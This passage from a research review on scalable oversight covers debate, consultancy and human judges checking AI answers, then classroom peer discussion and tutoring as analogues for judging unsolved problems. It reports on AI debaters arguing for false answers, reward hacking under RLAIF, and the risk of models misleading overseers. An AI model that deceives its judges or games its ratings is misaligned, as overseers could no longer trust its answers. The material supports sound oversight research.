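Another bias comes from knowing the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

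After their research, the freelancers scored 74%, no better than if they had simply believed the AI. The half who also received a list of research questions suggested by the same model scored 73%. Research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed any part of an answer became more confident in all of it. On an open problem, this would be a serious risk, because a wrong solution may contain many correct steps.

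Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. The group is too small to show that people do better without the AI's answer, but the result suggests that seeing the answer first didn't help much.

In a separate experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with the weaker model GPT-3.5. They answered 71% of the questions correctly, below the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Reading the arguments did not raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Although an overseer is most needed on these questions, Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

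They also reanalyzed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant outscored the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded simply by relying on their own answer when they knew it and trusting the assistant when they didn't. That strategy works only when people know things that the model does not, so it would not help with an open problem.

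### What debate should have to beat

A protocol can look good because it is compared with a weak alternative. Ordinary consultancy assigns the AI the wrong answer to argue for half the time, but outside an experiment, people ask an AI a question and it gives its best answer.

In 2024 Fabien Roger proposed a baseline called open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. If the AI would choose correctly 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy. A debate protocol that brings judges to 70% would then easily beat ordinary consultancy but do worse than just trusting the AI.

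Researchers have found it hard to improve on open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues compared it with open debate, in which one AI chooses its answer and another has to oppose it. AI judges did not consistently do better with debate overall; they did better when the AI had chosen the wrong answer but worse when it had chosen the right one. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy. Recchia has since studied debate directly with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

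Roger wanted an even stronger baseline, in which developers train the consultant to convince the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the usual debate experiments do not carry over to other protocols. They propose measuring how strongly each protocol rewards an AI for telling the truth rather than deceiving. This measure seems closer to what matters for training, where the judge's verdicts shape what the AI learns to say.

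### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as the baseline and changed debate to match it. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic then reads the solution and decides whether to agree, so neither has to argue for something it believes is false. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and the solution and has to say whether the solution is correct.

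The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers. They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy, because a judge that approves everything would have high accuracy whenever most solutions are right. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge has to do well on both to get a high score.

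| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over open consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

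The three large gains are statistically clear, although the first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. They came mostly from the judge catching more wrong solutions. In those pairings, debate cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A proposer defending its own work makes a judge more inclined to agree, but a critic can give a specific reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program fails.

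Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to learn from the critic. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to test what the critic said. The last column of the table shows how often the judge did its own checking in the cases where its verdict was correct. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Both pairings also had a weak critic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weak critic or the reduced checking matters more. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a general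 law.

In the pairings where debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the critic's skill roughly set the limit on how well the judge could do. Further rounds of argument made no difference, and a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not give the full benefit, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge more to read.

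In an online discussion of these results, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup is not really debate. Because the critic is free to agree, it looked to him more like a grader with some extra help. He argued that scalable oversight has to cope with AI systems that might try to mislead people, so an experiment should include one that does. He also worried that macro-F1 could favor debate merely because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and Nakasako replied that the three gains also appear in plain accuracy, at 8 to 11 points, and that they plan to test adversarial debate.

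Both baselines seem worth keeping. Open consultancy lets researchers measure whether debate improves on an AI that says what it believes, and assigning the AI a wrong answer lets them measure how well a protocol protects people from an AI that argues for something false. For an open problem, the more immediate worry is an AI that believes its wrong answer, which is closer to open consultancy. But a test in which the AI is right 60% or 70% of the time is weak evidence about problems on which it is nearly always wrong.

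### Why a convincing liar is hard to find

An adversarial test needs an AI that argues well for a false answer. Researchers in New York University's Alignment Research Group found this hard to achieve when they tried to study a large gap in expertise. They showed judges with no programming experience a short program and an input, and asked which of two outputs the program would produce. AI models argued for the answers, and the judges could also use a search engine.

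The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project in that form. In the first pilot, which used easy programs, GPT-4 Turbo argued so badly for wrong answers that the judges could tell they were wrong. The second pilot used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The researchers removed the hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the program running. The models still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder programs the honest side made too many as well.

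Judges did well under consultancy, which was the clearest sign of a problem with the experiment. If a consultant arguing for a wrong answer cannot fool a non-programmer, the experiment cannot test whether debate protects judges from being misled. The researcher who described the project therefore did not count it as evidence against debate.

The difficulty persists with better models. Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would end up arguing for the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a general stance throughout. Judges may also find it easier to catch an honest model playing a liar than a model with its own reasons to deceive, so high accuracy against role-playing models could make oversight look safer than it is.

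### Training models with debate

Debate is ultimately meant to train AI systems, but a debater that practices winning may get better at fooling the judge. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Earlier, *NYU Debate Training Update* had described preliminary experiments in which judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Judges also became more accurate in baselines without the features that make debate distinctive, so having two sides may not have caused the improvement.

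Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high ratings without doing the task well, but accuracy still leveled off below what training on the correct answers achieved.

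One reason they suggest for the limit is that, when the first debater gives a flawed solution, learning to point out a mistake is much easier than learning to convince the judge of the right solution. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that critics helped mostly by getting wrong solutions rejected. If this pattern holds more widely, debate will be better at weeding out bad answers to open problems than at confirming good ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues caution that results may differ on tasks whose outputs are ambiguous or hard for people to evaluate.

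### What a withheld key reveals and what it rules out

Experimenters who have an answer key that the judges can't see can tell whether a judge learned something or merely became more confident. They could count the 19 people whom debate corrected and the 4 whom it misled. They also found that freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers often became more confident in wrong ones while feeling that they were making progress. Nobody could have discovered either result on open problems, which have no answer key.

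A question can have an answer key only if somebody has already settled it. In these experiments, the evidence for the right answer was a passage in a story, a published article or a program that anyone can run. The debater defending the supersonic ban could cite Concorde. A debater with the right answer to an open problem may have only a long new argument, perhaps an obfuscated one whose flaws neither side can locate. The human-judge experiments therefore mainly measure how well debate conveys what is already known, and provide little evidence about how well people assess reasoning that is new to everyone.

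Most of the experiments also guaranteed the judge that one of two answers was right. Elasky and colleagues instead let the judge reject a solution without accepting another, and a test aimed at open problems would have to do the same. Even then, the numbers would not apply directly to unsolved questions, because a judge's precision falls when correct answers are rare, as they could easily be for such questions.

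Checking for the conditions under which debate worked also requires an answer key. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before anyone relies on debate, that the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Nobody can check this on an open problem. It can be checked on similar solved problems, but the critic could lose its advantage when the problems become too hard for it. Voting and confidence thresholds have the same weakness, since a panel helps only if its members are right more often than not, and a threshold of 85% confidence is useful only if someone has measured how often people that confident are right.

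Without an answer key, researchers can still record whether a judge tested the critic's objection or only repeated it, whether confidence went up after hearing one side, and whether judges who worked separately agreed. In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate helped only the judges that kept checking. The same behavior would be worth recording when people judge answers to unsolved questions, since a few of those answers will eventually turn out to be right or wrong.

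## Classroom experiments with groups and tutors who lack the answer

When Carro and colleagues let small groups discuss an AI debate, the groups did not become more accurate, but discussion usually does help in classrooms. The physicist Eric Mazur popularized peer instruction, in which students answer a multiple-choice question about a concept, discuss it with their neighbors and answer it again. Crouch and Mazur reported in 2001 that 59% of wrong answers in physics classes became right after discussion, while 13% of right answers became wrong.

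Tin Tin Su, a biologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, used clickers in her lectures and saw the same rise. She told Inside Higher Ed she worried that students might be choosing B because a neighbor said it was right, rather than learning from each other. On an open problem, no neighbor has the right answer to pass on, so only learning from each other would help.

### Groups in which nobody starts with the right answer

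Su, Michelle Smith and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the two apart and published it in the journal *Science* in January 2009. They ran it 16 times over a semester in an introductory genetics course:

1. Each student answers a question alone.
2. The students discuss it with their neighbors, in groups that averaged about three people according to Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73*.
3. Each student answers the same question again. The instructor has not explained anything, revealed the answer or shown how the class voted.
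4. Each student answers a new question alone. It concerns the same concept but has a different story.

The fourth step tests whether students learned from the discussion, because a student who only copied an answer in step 3 has nothing to copy in step 4. Bruff (2009), in *Article: Smith et al. (2009)*, reported that on average 52% of students were right at first, 68% after discussion and 73% on the new question. Among students who went from wrong to right during the discussion, 77% also got the new question right, so most of them had evidently learned something they could use again.

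More surprisingly, students who were wrong both before and after the discussion did better than chance on the new question. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.*, gives the sample as 350 students and reports that 44% of this group answered the new question correctly. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. If the students who now understood the concept always got the new question right and the others guessed, about a quarter of the group had understood it. Smith and colleagues speculated that these students had been making sense of the concept during the discussion but could not apply it until they saw a new question.

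In *Peer Instruction*, Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment in two computing courses, computer architecture (51 students) and theory of computation (45 students). The table shows the share of students who got the new question right, grouped by how they had answered the first one.

| First question, before → after discussion | Genetics | Architecture | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
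| Right → right | 90% | 76% | 62% |
| Wrong → right | 77% | 68% | 53% |
| Wrong → wrong | 44% | 40% | 28% |

In all three courses, students who found the right answer during discussion did nearly as well on the new question as students who had answered correctly before it. The result for students who were wrong both before and after discussion was less consistent across the courses. In the theory course, 28% of them answered the new question correctly, which is close to guessing.

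Even the 44% does not show that discussion helped, because the 2009 experiment had no comparison group that skipped it. Some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking time or from meeting the concept twice. Bruff suggested having some students discuss the first question while others spent the same time thinking about it alone. A student who was wrong twice may also have sat next to someone who was right but unconvincing, so the figure does not isolate groups in which nobody had the answer.

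The hardest questions give better evidence about those groups. Only 16% of students got these right at first, 32% did after discussion, and 54% got the new question right. If 16% of students are right and groups of three form at random, about 59% of the groups have no right member. At most 41% of students could then have learned the answer from someone in their group, which is fewer than the 54% who got the new question right.

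The remaining 13 points are not quite proof. If every student with a right neighbor had then answered the new question correctly, lucky guesses by everyone else could have made up the difference. But this is hard to believe when only 32% voted for the right answer just after talking to those neighbors. Students may also sit near others who make the same mistakes, in which case even fewer groups had a right member. So some groups probably reached an understanding that none of their members had at the start.

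An explanation from someone who knew the answer still helped. In a 2011 follow-up, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning from In-Class Concept Questions*, Smith and colleagues compared peer discussion, instructor explanation, and the two combined among 150 students in a genetics course for biology majors. Discussion and explanation worked about equally well alone, but discussion followed by explanation worked much better than either. It also took longer, at nearly five minutes per question compared with about three for discussion and two for explanation. This time, the instructor told even the discussion-only students which option was right before they saw the new question.

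### How much of the improvement is copying

Researchers teaching six psychology classes later tested the copying explanation more directly. Their 208 students answered 86 questions in all, first alone and then after talking to a partner, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 each time. If students simply adopt the answer of whoever is more confident, these ratings should predict who changes their mind.

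Students averaged 64% correct before discussion and 72% afterwards. If every pair had gone with its more confident member's answer, the average would have been 69%. Following the more confident partner could explain more than half of the improvement, but not all of it.

When partners disagreed, their final answer matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time. Among students with the same confidence and equally confident partners, the odds of keeping an answer were about 4.5 times higher if it was right. The students did not know which answer was right, so something in the discussion must have favored it. The researchers think that explaining a wrong answer aloud exposes its gaps.

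Accuracy would have reached 80% if pairs had always chosen the right answer when either partner had it. They did not always do so, as the theory of demonstrability would suggest.

Students who began with the same wrong answer as their partner switched to the right one only about one time in ten, by a rough calculation from the published percentages, compared with 42% of the time for students who were wrong but disagreed with their partner. When partners agreed, their confidence rose by about a point on average. It rose more when the shared answer was right, but in both cases an observer without the answer key would see two people who agree and feel surer than before.

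By a similar calculation, about seven in ten of the students in pairs where neither partner was right had the same wrong answer as their partner. Students chose their own neighbors, and the researchers suggest that random pairs would disagree more and so have more to discuss.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. The psychology students answered the same question twice, and a pair that agreed on a wrong answer usually kept it. The genetics students went on to a new question, where some of those who had kept a wrong answer did better. A group can apparently make progress on a concept while still answering the current question wrong.

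Discussion can also fail because people keep quiet about errors they notice. The University of Georgia's *Correcting peers is key in small-group learning* describes recordings of a group of students who had some success at solving problems but never directly corrected each other. When one student said something that another knew was wrong, the other gently changed the subject. Anyone who took the lack of objections as a sign of sound reasoning would have been misled.

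### Tutors who do not know the subject

In problem-based learning, as Leary, Walker and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning*, each group of students has a tutor. The students start with a problem, such as a patient's case, and list what they already know and what they need to find out. The tutor asks about their reasoning, keeps the discussion going and avoids telling them what to look for. Over time, the students take over the questioning.

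It isn't obvious that a tutor needs to know the answer to do any of this. McMaster University, where the method began, at first favored tutors from outside the subject, because faculty members who knew the subject tended to go back to lecturing. Educators have argued ever since about whether this was wise.

Leary and colleagues combined 223 results from 94 studies and found that students in problem-based courses did somewhat better than students in lecture courses. The difference between the group averages was 0.24 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which means the average student in a problem-based course would outscore about 59% of the students in a lecture course. This result compares teaching methods, not kinds of tutor.

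Leary and colleagues split the results by who had taught the problem-based course. The course's advantage over lectures was about the same whether the tutors were experts, novices (0.25) or a mixture of the two. They concluded that a tutor's expertise in the subject is unrelated to how much students learn.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The categories measured education rather than knowledge of the problem, since an "expert" had at least one more degree than the students and a "novice" had the same level of education. Sixty of the 223 results lacked the information needed to classify the tutors. Experts and novices also mostly taught in different studies, with different students and exams, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect of expertise.

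A randomized trial at the University of Calgary, published in 2010, avoided some of these problems. It assigned 11 groups of first-year medical students (151 students) to different tutors for a 12-week course on the heart and lungs. Five groups had only heart and lung specialists. Three had only general physicians who were known for teaching well and had 80 hours of training in teaching. The other three had some sessions with each kind of tutor.

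The specialists' students averaged 76.1% on the final exam, the general physicians' students averaged 79.5%, and students in groups with both kinds of tutor averaged 78.2%. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.11). After adjusting for the students' earlier exam results, the researchers estimated that tutors with teaching expertise added 2.7 points, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 5.4. That range is probably too narrow, because they analyzed students individually even though whole groups had shared the same kind of tutor.

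These general physicians had some knowledge of the subject, since they were internists, family doctors and an emergency physician, who would all see patients with heart and lung disease. Every tutor also received a guide with suggested answers written by a specialist. The trial therefore compared two kinds of doctor who both had an answer key, and it provides little evidence about tutors who have neither the knowledge nor the key.

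### Why the studies of tutors disagree

An earlier randomized experiment, in which the tutors differed more in knowledge, found the opposite. *The 'expert' in problem-based and case-biased learning* (Hay and Katsikitis, 2001) compared two tutors teaching fourth-year medical students about eating disorders. One was a psychiatrist who had treated patients, taught and done research in the area, and the other was a psychologist with no clinical training in it. The psychiatrist's students scored higher on the final test, even though students rated the psychologist's teaching higher. With only one tutor on each side, other differences between the two could explain the result. But it is a reason not to judge a tutor by how well the sessions seem to go.

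Mlika, Zorgati and Mezni (2022), in *The Impact of Tutor Expertise on the Students' Scores in Active Learning*, combined this experiment with others, covering 3,169 students. Their pooled result favors non-experts by 0.84 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 1.46. Taken at face value, this would mean that students learn more from tutors who know less. However, the studies did not agree on what an expert was. Some of the comparisons were:

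| Counted as expert | Counted as non-expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dentists with specific knowledge of the subject | General dentists | No difference |
| Psychiatrist experienced in the topic | Psychologist without clinical training in it | The psychiatrist's students scored higher |
| Tutors who gave direct guidance | Tutors who taught as usual | Direct guidance improved understanding |
| Tutors who facilitated discussion | Tutors who did not | Slightly larger gain without facilitation (p = 0.08) |
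| Lenient tutors | Strict tutors | The tutors gave the scores themselves |

Only the first two rows concern whether tutors knew the subject, since all the tutors in the third row did. The last row is even stranger, because lenient tutors are likely to give higher scores whatever their students have learned.

The pooled figure is also hard to reconcile with the individual results. Mlika and colleagues counted eight comparisons with no significant difference, five that favored the experts and one that favored the non-experts. The last is the comparison in the fourth row, where the "non-experts" were tutors who did less to facilitate discussion. I², a standard measure of disagreement between studies, was 98%, which means that almost all of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. Mlika and colleagues averaged the results with a method that assumes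 a single common effect, which makes little sense when the studies differ this much. They say the results are inconclusive and cannot support recommendations.

Differences in the course materials may explain more of the disagreement than differences in the tutors. Davis and colleagues found in 1992 that students learned more from expert tutors, but in 1994 they found that this advantage disappeared when the case was highly structured. A detailed case with a tutor guide provides much of the knowledge a tutor would otherwise need to be an expert to have. The Calgary trial used materials of this kind, and the researchers thought the materials might have made expertise less important.

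The tutor's knowledge seems to matter more when the materials give less guidance. In an earlier experiment at Calgary, groups came up with about twice as many topics to investigate per case when their tutor was an expert on the case. An open problem has no materials to guide the group, so deciding what to investigate would be a large part of the work.

Students seem to value both knowledge and teaching skill. Groves, Rego and O'Rourke (2005), in *Tutoring in problem-based learning medical curricula*, collected 702 student evaluations of tutors in a first-year medical program. Tutors got higher overall ratings when they used their knowledge to help the group and when they understood students' lives. Yet tutors with medical qualifications did not get significantly higher overall ratings than those without. This may be because the first year was mostly basic science, where a biochemist without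 a medical degree might have been the real expert. As Hay and Katsikitis found, a tutor's ratings can also differ from what the students learn.

### Learning from a wrong answer and accepting it

These results do not carry over directly to overseeing AI, as the hard genetics questions show. After discussion, 32% of the students' answers were right, so a teacher without the answer key who accepted those answers would have been wrong about two times in three. Students did better on the next question, which 54% got right, but that would not have corrected the answers the teacher had already accepted.

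One of the computing students in the experiment by Porter and colleagues also recalled that the group had reached a wrong conclusion several times and understood the concepts better as a result. An overseer deciding whether to accept an answer cannot excuse a wrong conclusion because it improved someone's understanding.

The evidence on tutors has the same limitation. The exams tested whether students had learned established medicine, and the course designers already knew the answers. None of these experiments asked tutors to decide, without an answer key, which of their groups' conclusions were right. A tutor can ask useful questions about a diagnosis and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Leary and colleagues note that tutors should be very familiar with the problem and the usual ways of solving it, but nobody can have that familiarity with an open problem.

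Instructors had also chosen questions that fit what the class had just studied, and one of the options was always right. Groups that started without the answer could therefore reach it by combining what their members already knew. An open problem may require an idea that nobody has had yet, and then more discussion may only make people more confident in the best wrong answer available.

Researchers could easily run a closer test by giving tutors the groups' answers and reasoning but not the answer key, asking them to accept or reject each answer, and comparing their verdicts with the key. Varying how much the tutors knew would show whether skill at questioning can make up for missing knowledge when judging answers. Research courses are even closer to open problems, but they have no key for scoring the verdicts.

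The new question in the genetics experiment may be more useful to an overseer than the discussion before it. Porter and colleagues describe two topics in the architecture course that drew almost identical class votes, both before and after discussion. Answers to the new questions then showed that students had understood one topic well and the other poorly. An overseer could similarly ask an AI to apply the method behind its answer to a related problem with a known solution. Failure would be a reason to doubt the original answer, though success would not prove it right.

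Choosing the related problem is difficult. Porter and colleagues had outside experts confirm that the questions in each pair tested the same concept at the same difficulty. Even so, more than a third of the theory students who had been right twice got the new question wrong. The students apparently found the questions less similar than did the experts who wrote and checked them. With an open problem, an overseer would have to judge how similar the two problems are without having seen a solution to one of them.

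## How teachers guide an inquiry whose answer they do not know

Teachers of open inquiry regularly have to judge results that nobody can look up, and researchers have interviewed and recorded some of them.

In Biomind, an Israeli program, students in the last two years of high school carry out their own investigation instead of the usual biology practicals. They start from something they have seen outdoors, such as a plant that seems to stop other species from growing near it, and investigate three linked questions about it. In *The Spectrum of Dynamic Inquiry Teaching Practices*, Zion, Cohen and Amir (2007) followed ten Biomind teachers, each with one class, over two school years. They interviewed every teacher twice and read students' proposals, logs and portfolios, including the teachers' corrections.

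A teacher who cannot say whether a result is correct can still ask how the students got it. Several of the ten teachers wanted students to change one variable at a time and compare the result with a control. One teacher's example of a poor project was one in which the students had run each experiment only once. Students also had to keep a log of what they did, which some found hard because they saw no need for it. Teachers could get a second opinion on a proposal before the experiments began, and one sent a proposal to two colleagues for comments.

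Repeating an experiment catches accidents but not a mistake in its design. Suppose students think that a plant releases a chemical that stunts its neighbors, when in fact it only shades them. Each time they repeat the experiment, they will get the same result and blame the chemical. A better test would be to grow the neighbors in full light, in soil from beside the plant. If they grow normally, the students have good reason to doubt the chemical explanation.

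One teacher said students found it hard to decide whether an unexpected result was a real finding or a technical failure. The teachers were not always well equipped to help. A group of them discussed repeatability and sample size and concluded that not everyone understood the terms.

Many of the teachers dealt with this by steering students toward questions that the teachers knew how to handle. One wanted at least one of the three questions to be "safe", with a fairly predictable answer, so the students would have some success. Another thought an inquiry was bad if the teacher knew where it would end. A safe question can also test the students' technique, though the first teacher did not mention this. If students can't get the predictable result, their technique may be faulty, and their surprising results deserve less trust.

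### Keeping rival explanations in play

Teachers often settle a question as soon as students start to struggle with it. *Desirable uncertainty in science teaching* studied 14 American middle-school teachers through interviews and observation. The teachers thought uncertainty could make students curious but were quick to reduce it during lessons.

Ying-Chih Chen, an education researcher at Arizona State University, has studied teachers who keep a question open longer. *Teacher strategies to support student navigation of uncertainty* (Ha, Chen and Park, 2024) summarizes this work in three steps. The teacher first raises uncertainty, for example by pointing out something ambiguous. The teacher then maintains it by having the class discuss conflicting ideas, and finally reduces it by connecting the problem to things the students already understand.

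Ha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of student uncertainty. In one lesson they describe, students compared two plants standing in bottles of water, one with lotion blocking the pores in its leaves. The water level fell further in the bottle holding the plant without lotion. Students might not know why a plant with open pores uses more water, which is conceptual uncertainty. They might also wonder whether the comparison was fair, which is epistemic uncertainty.

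A teacher can help with the second kind without knowing the explanation. If a student suspects that one bottle stood in a warmer place, the class can swap the bottles and measure again. If the student is right, the faster water loss will stay with the warm place, and if the pores are responsible, it will move with the plant. The two explanations predict different results, so the new measurements will contradict at least one of them.

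Other researchers have looked at how such discussions begin and develop:

- Watkins, Hammer and colleagues (2018), in *Positioning as Not-Understanding*, analyzed eight episodes of classroom science. They found that a student who openly admits to being confused can start a class's inquiry or keep it going.
- Chen, Benus and Hernandez (2019), in *Managing uncertainty in scientific argumentation*, studied 24 videos of whole-class discussions led by two middle-school teachers. Moments of uncertainty helped students work toward more coherent explanations, especially when they understood what a scientific argument needs.
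- Chen (2020), in *Dialogic Pathways to Manage Uncertainty for Productive Engagement in Scientific Argumentation*, followed 15 fifth-grade discussions over 20 weeks. Students gradually took over the lead from the teacher, but still needed help to use evidence and other resources well.
- Eve Manz and Enrique Suárez worked on lesson planning with elementary-school teachers. Ha and colleagues report three strategies from their 2018 study: start with a complex phenomenon, repeat and revise investigations, and encourage students to think differently from one another.

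These lessons were mostly about established science, such as ecosystems, the human body, and day and night. A teacher who withholds the answer can let a discussion run and step in if it goes badly wrong, but a teacher who doesn't know the answer can't do this. Ha and colleagues also had teachers stress that consensus was a sound way to validate an argument. That does little harm when someone in the room can correct the class later, but it would be risky on an open problem, since the psychology students who shared a wrong answer also became more confident after talking.

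The samples limit what anyone can conclude. Ha and colleagues picked one teacher from a workshop of five and another from a workshop of three, each time because she had worked most actively with the researchers. Such case studies show that a method is possible and what followed when one teacher used it. Without a comparable class taught differently, they cannot establish that the method caused the progress or how often it would fail elsewhere. The researchers also did not measure whether keeping a question open makes a class more likely to eventually accept the right answer.

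### From a conjecture to a proof

In mathematics, a class can sometimes decide whether an answer is right, because anyone who can follow a proof can check it. French teachers have built lessons around this since Gilbert Arsac and colleagues in Lyon developed the *problème ouvert* ("open problem"), in which students have to find their own method but the teacher normally knows the solution. Denise Grenier and Charles Payan later proposed research situations for the classroom, which start from an easily understood question close to ones that mathematicians have not settled.

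Aldon (2023), in *Quanto è importante risolvere e far risolvere problemi?*, describes a grade-11 class working on a *problème ouvert* about fractions. The students first had to work out whether they could find two different natural numbers *a* and *b* such that 1/*a* + 1/*b* = 1, then three such numbers, then four, and so on. Seven groups worked for an hour while observers recorded them.

One group of four assumed that the first question had a solution. They rearranged the equation until they got 1 = 1, which did not help. Then they noticed that 1/2 + 1/2 works but uses the same number twice. One student insisted that there was a solution but could not explain it. The group moved on to the second question and used a calculator to find that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

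When they returned to the first question, they saw that 1/2 + 1/3 is only 5/6, and that 1/3 + 1/4 is even further from 1. Larger numbers would make the sum smaller still. They gave up their conjecture and wrote on their poster that the task was impossible, because 1 and 2 give too much and 2 and 3 give too little. This is almost a proof, but they also needed to say that 1 paired with any other number gives too much, and that every remaining pair gives less than 5/6.

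Another group also wrote "impossible", but with a much worse argument. They correctly turned the equation into *a* + *b* = *ab* but stopped there, as if no numbers could satisfy it, although 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. The missing step was to rewrite the equation as (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) = 1, which shows that both numbers must be 2, so they cannot be different. One member of the group had understood why the task was impossible but explained it confusingly, and a classmate had to ask twice for the reason.

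A teacher marking only the answers would give both groups full credit. A teacher without an answer key would have no good reason to believe the second poster's conclusion. The teacher had the students write posters so that they would have to justify their reasoning, and the students were the first to check the arguments, by questioning each other. As Aldon points out, one example would have proved a "yes", but a "no" needs an argument that covers every pair of numbers.

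Students have less reason to argue if the teacher has already told them who is right. Georget and Labrousse (2012), in *Expérimentation d'une ressource pour une situation de recherche et de preuve*, say that teachers often approve answers before the class has discussed them, sometimes without meaning to. They gave a primary teacher with ten years' experience a written guide to a problem for 9- and 10-year-olds. The problem is to find how many straight lines are needed to join every pair of a given number of points on a circle. With six points, each point is joined to five others, which makes 30, but this counts every line twice, so there are 15.

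The guide advised the teacher not to confirm any answer before the debate. The children explored the problem on their own, as intended. But when they presented their work, the teacher spent about eight of the 20 minutes leading them with directed questions, and afterwards admitted to talking too much. This was a single lesson, so it shows only that written advice may not be enough.

### When the mathematician does not know either

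PRIMES STEP, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives students of about middle-school age mathematical questions that nobody has answered. Slava Gerovitch, who directs the wider PRIMES program, and Tanya Khovanova, the mathematician who teaches the classes, describe the program in *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026). Each of its two groups has about ten students and usually writes one or two papers a year.

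Their first project was about an imaginary coin called the alternator. Each time someone puts it on a balance scale, it switches between weighing the same as a real coin and weighing less. The students had to work out the smallest number of weighings that is certain to find one alternator among *N* coins. This is harder than finding an ordinary light coin, because two coins that balance may include the alternator.

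For most of the year, Khovanova tries not to think about the project herself, so that the students do the research. She sends them a draft with questions highlighted, and they choose which ones to answer. She likes two or three students to answer the same question, because they often make mistakes and an answer is more reliable when several of them reach it. Every week she goes through their work for useful ideas and asks for proofs of new statements and any missing steps. The students also search the literature to see what others have done.

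Two students can easily make the same mistake, so the proof is a stronger check than their agreement. Journals provide another check, and some hide the authors' names from reviewers, who then do not know how young the authors are. Gerovitch and Khovanova report that most of the papers have been published or submitted, but they do not report how many errors each check catches.

Khovanova also has to decide when to stop. She closes the project to new questions around March, near the end of the school year, and the group then decides which results fit together in a paper. The paper can leave out whatever the students have not proved, but an overseer who needs a yes or no by a deadline may not have that option.

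Khovanova knows the field, although she does not know the answers to her students' questions. When a student suggested researching negative number bases, she knew that mathematicians had studied them for over a century and that the group would need a more specific question. She can also see when an argument skips a step. David Harvey was in a similar position with the multiplication algorithm.

Some of the Biomind teachers lacked subject knowledge or research experience as well as the answer. One would not let students choose freely because the teacher was not proficient in some subjects. Another had never done any real scientific research. A third had enough experience to cope with not knowing the result but still found that it took effort. A teacher who does not know plant biology may never think to ask whether shade might explain the stunted neighbors. General questions such as "Did you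 use a control?" help only if somebody can tell whether it was the right control.

### The dispute over guidance

In 2006, the psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance, including inquiry and problem-based learning, does not work for novices. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and a novice searching for a solution uses that capacity on the search and learns little. Experts can manage with less guidance because they already know what to look for.

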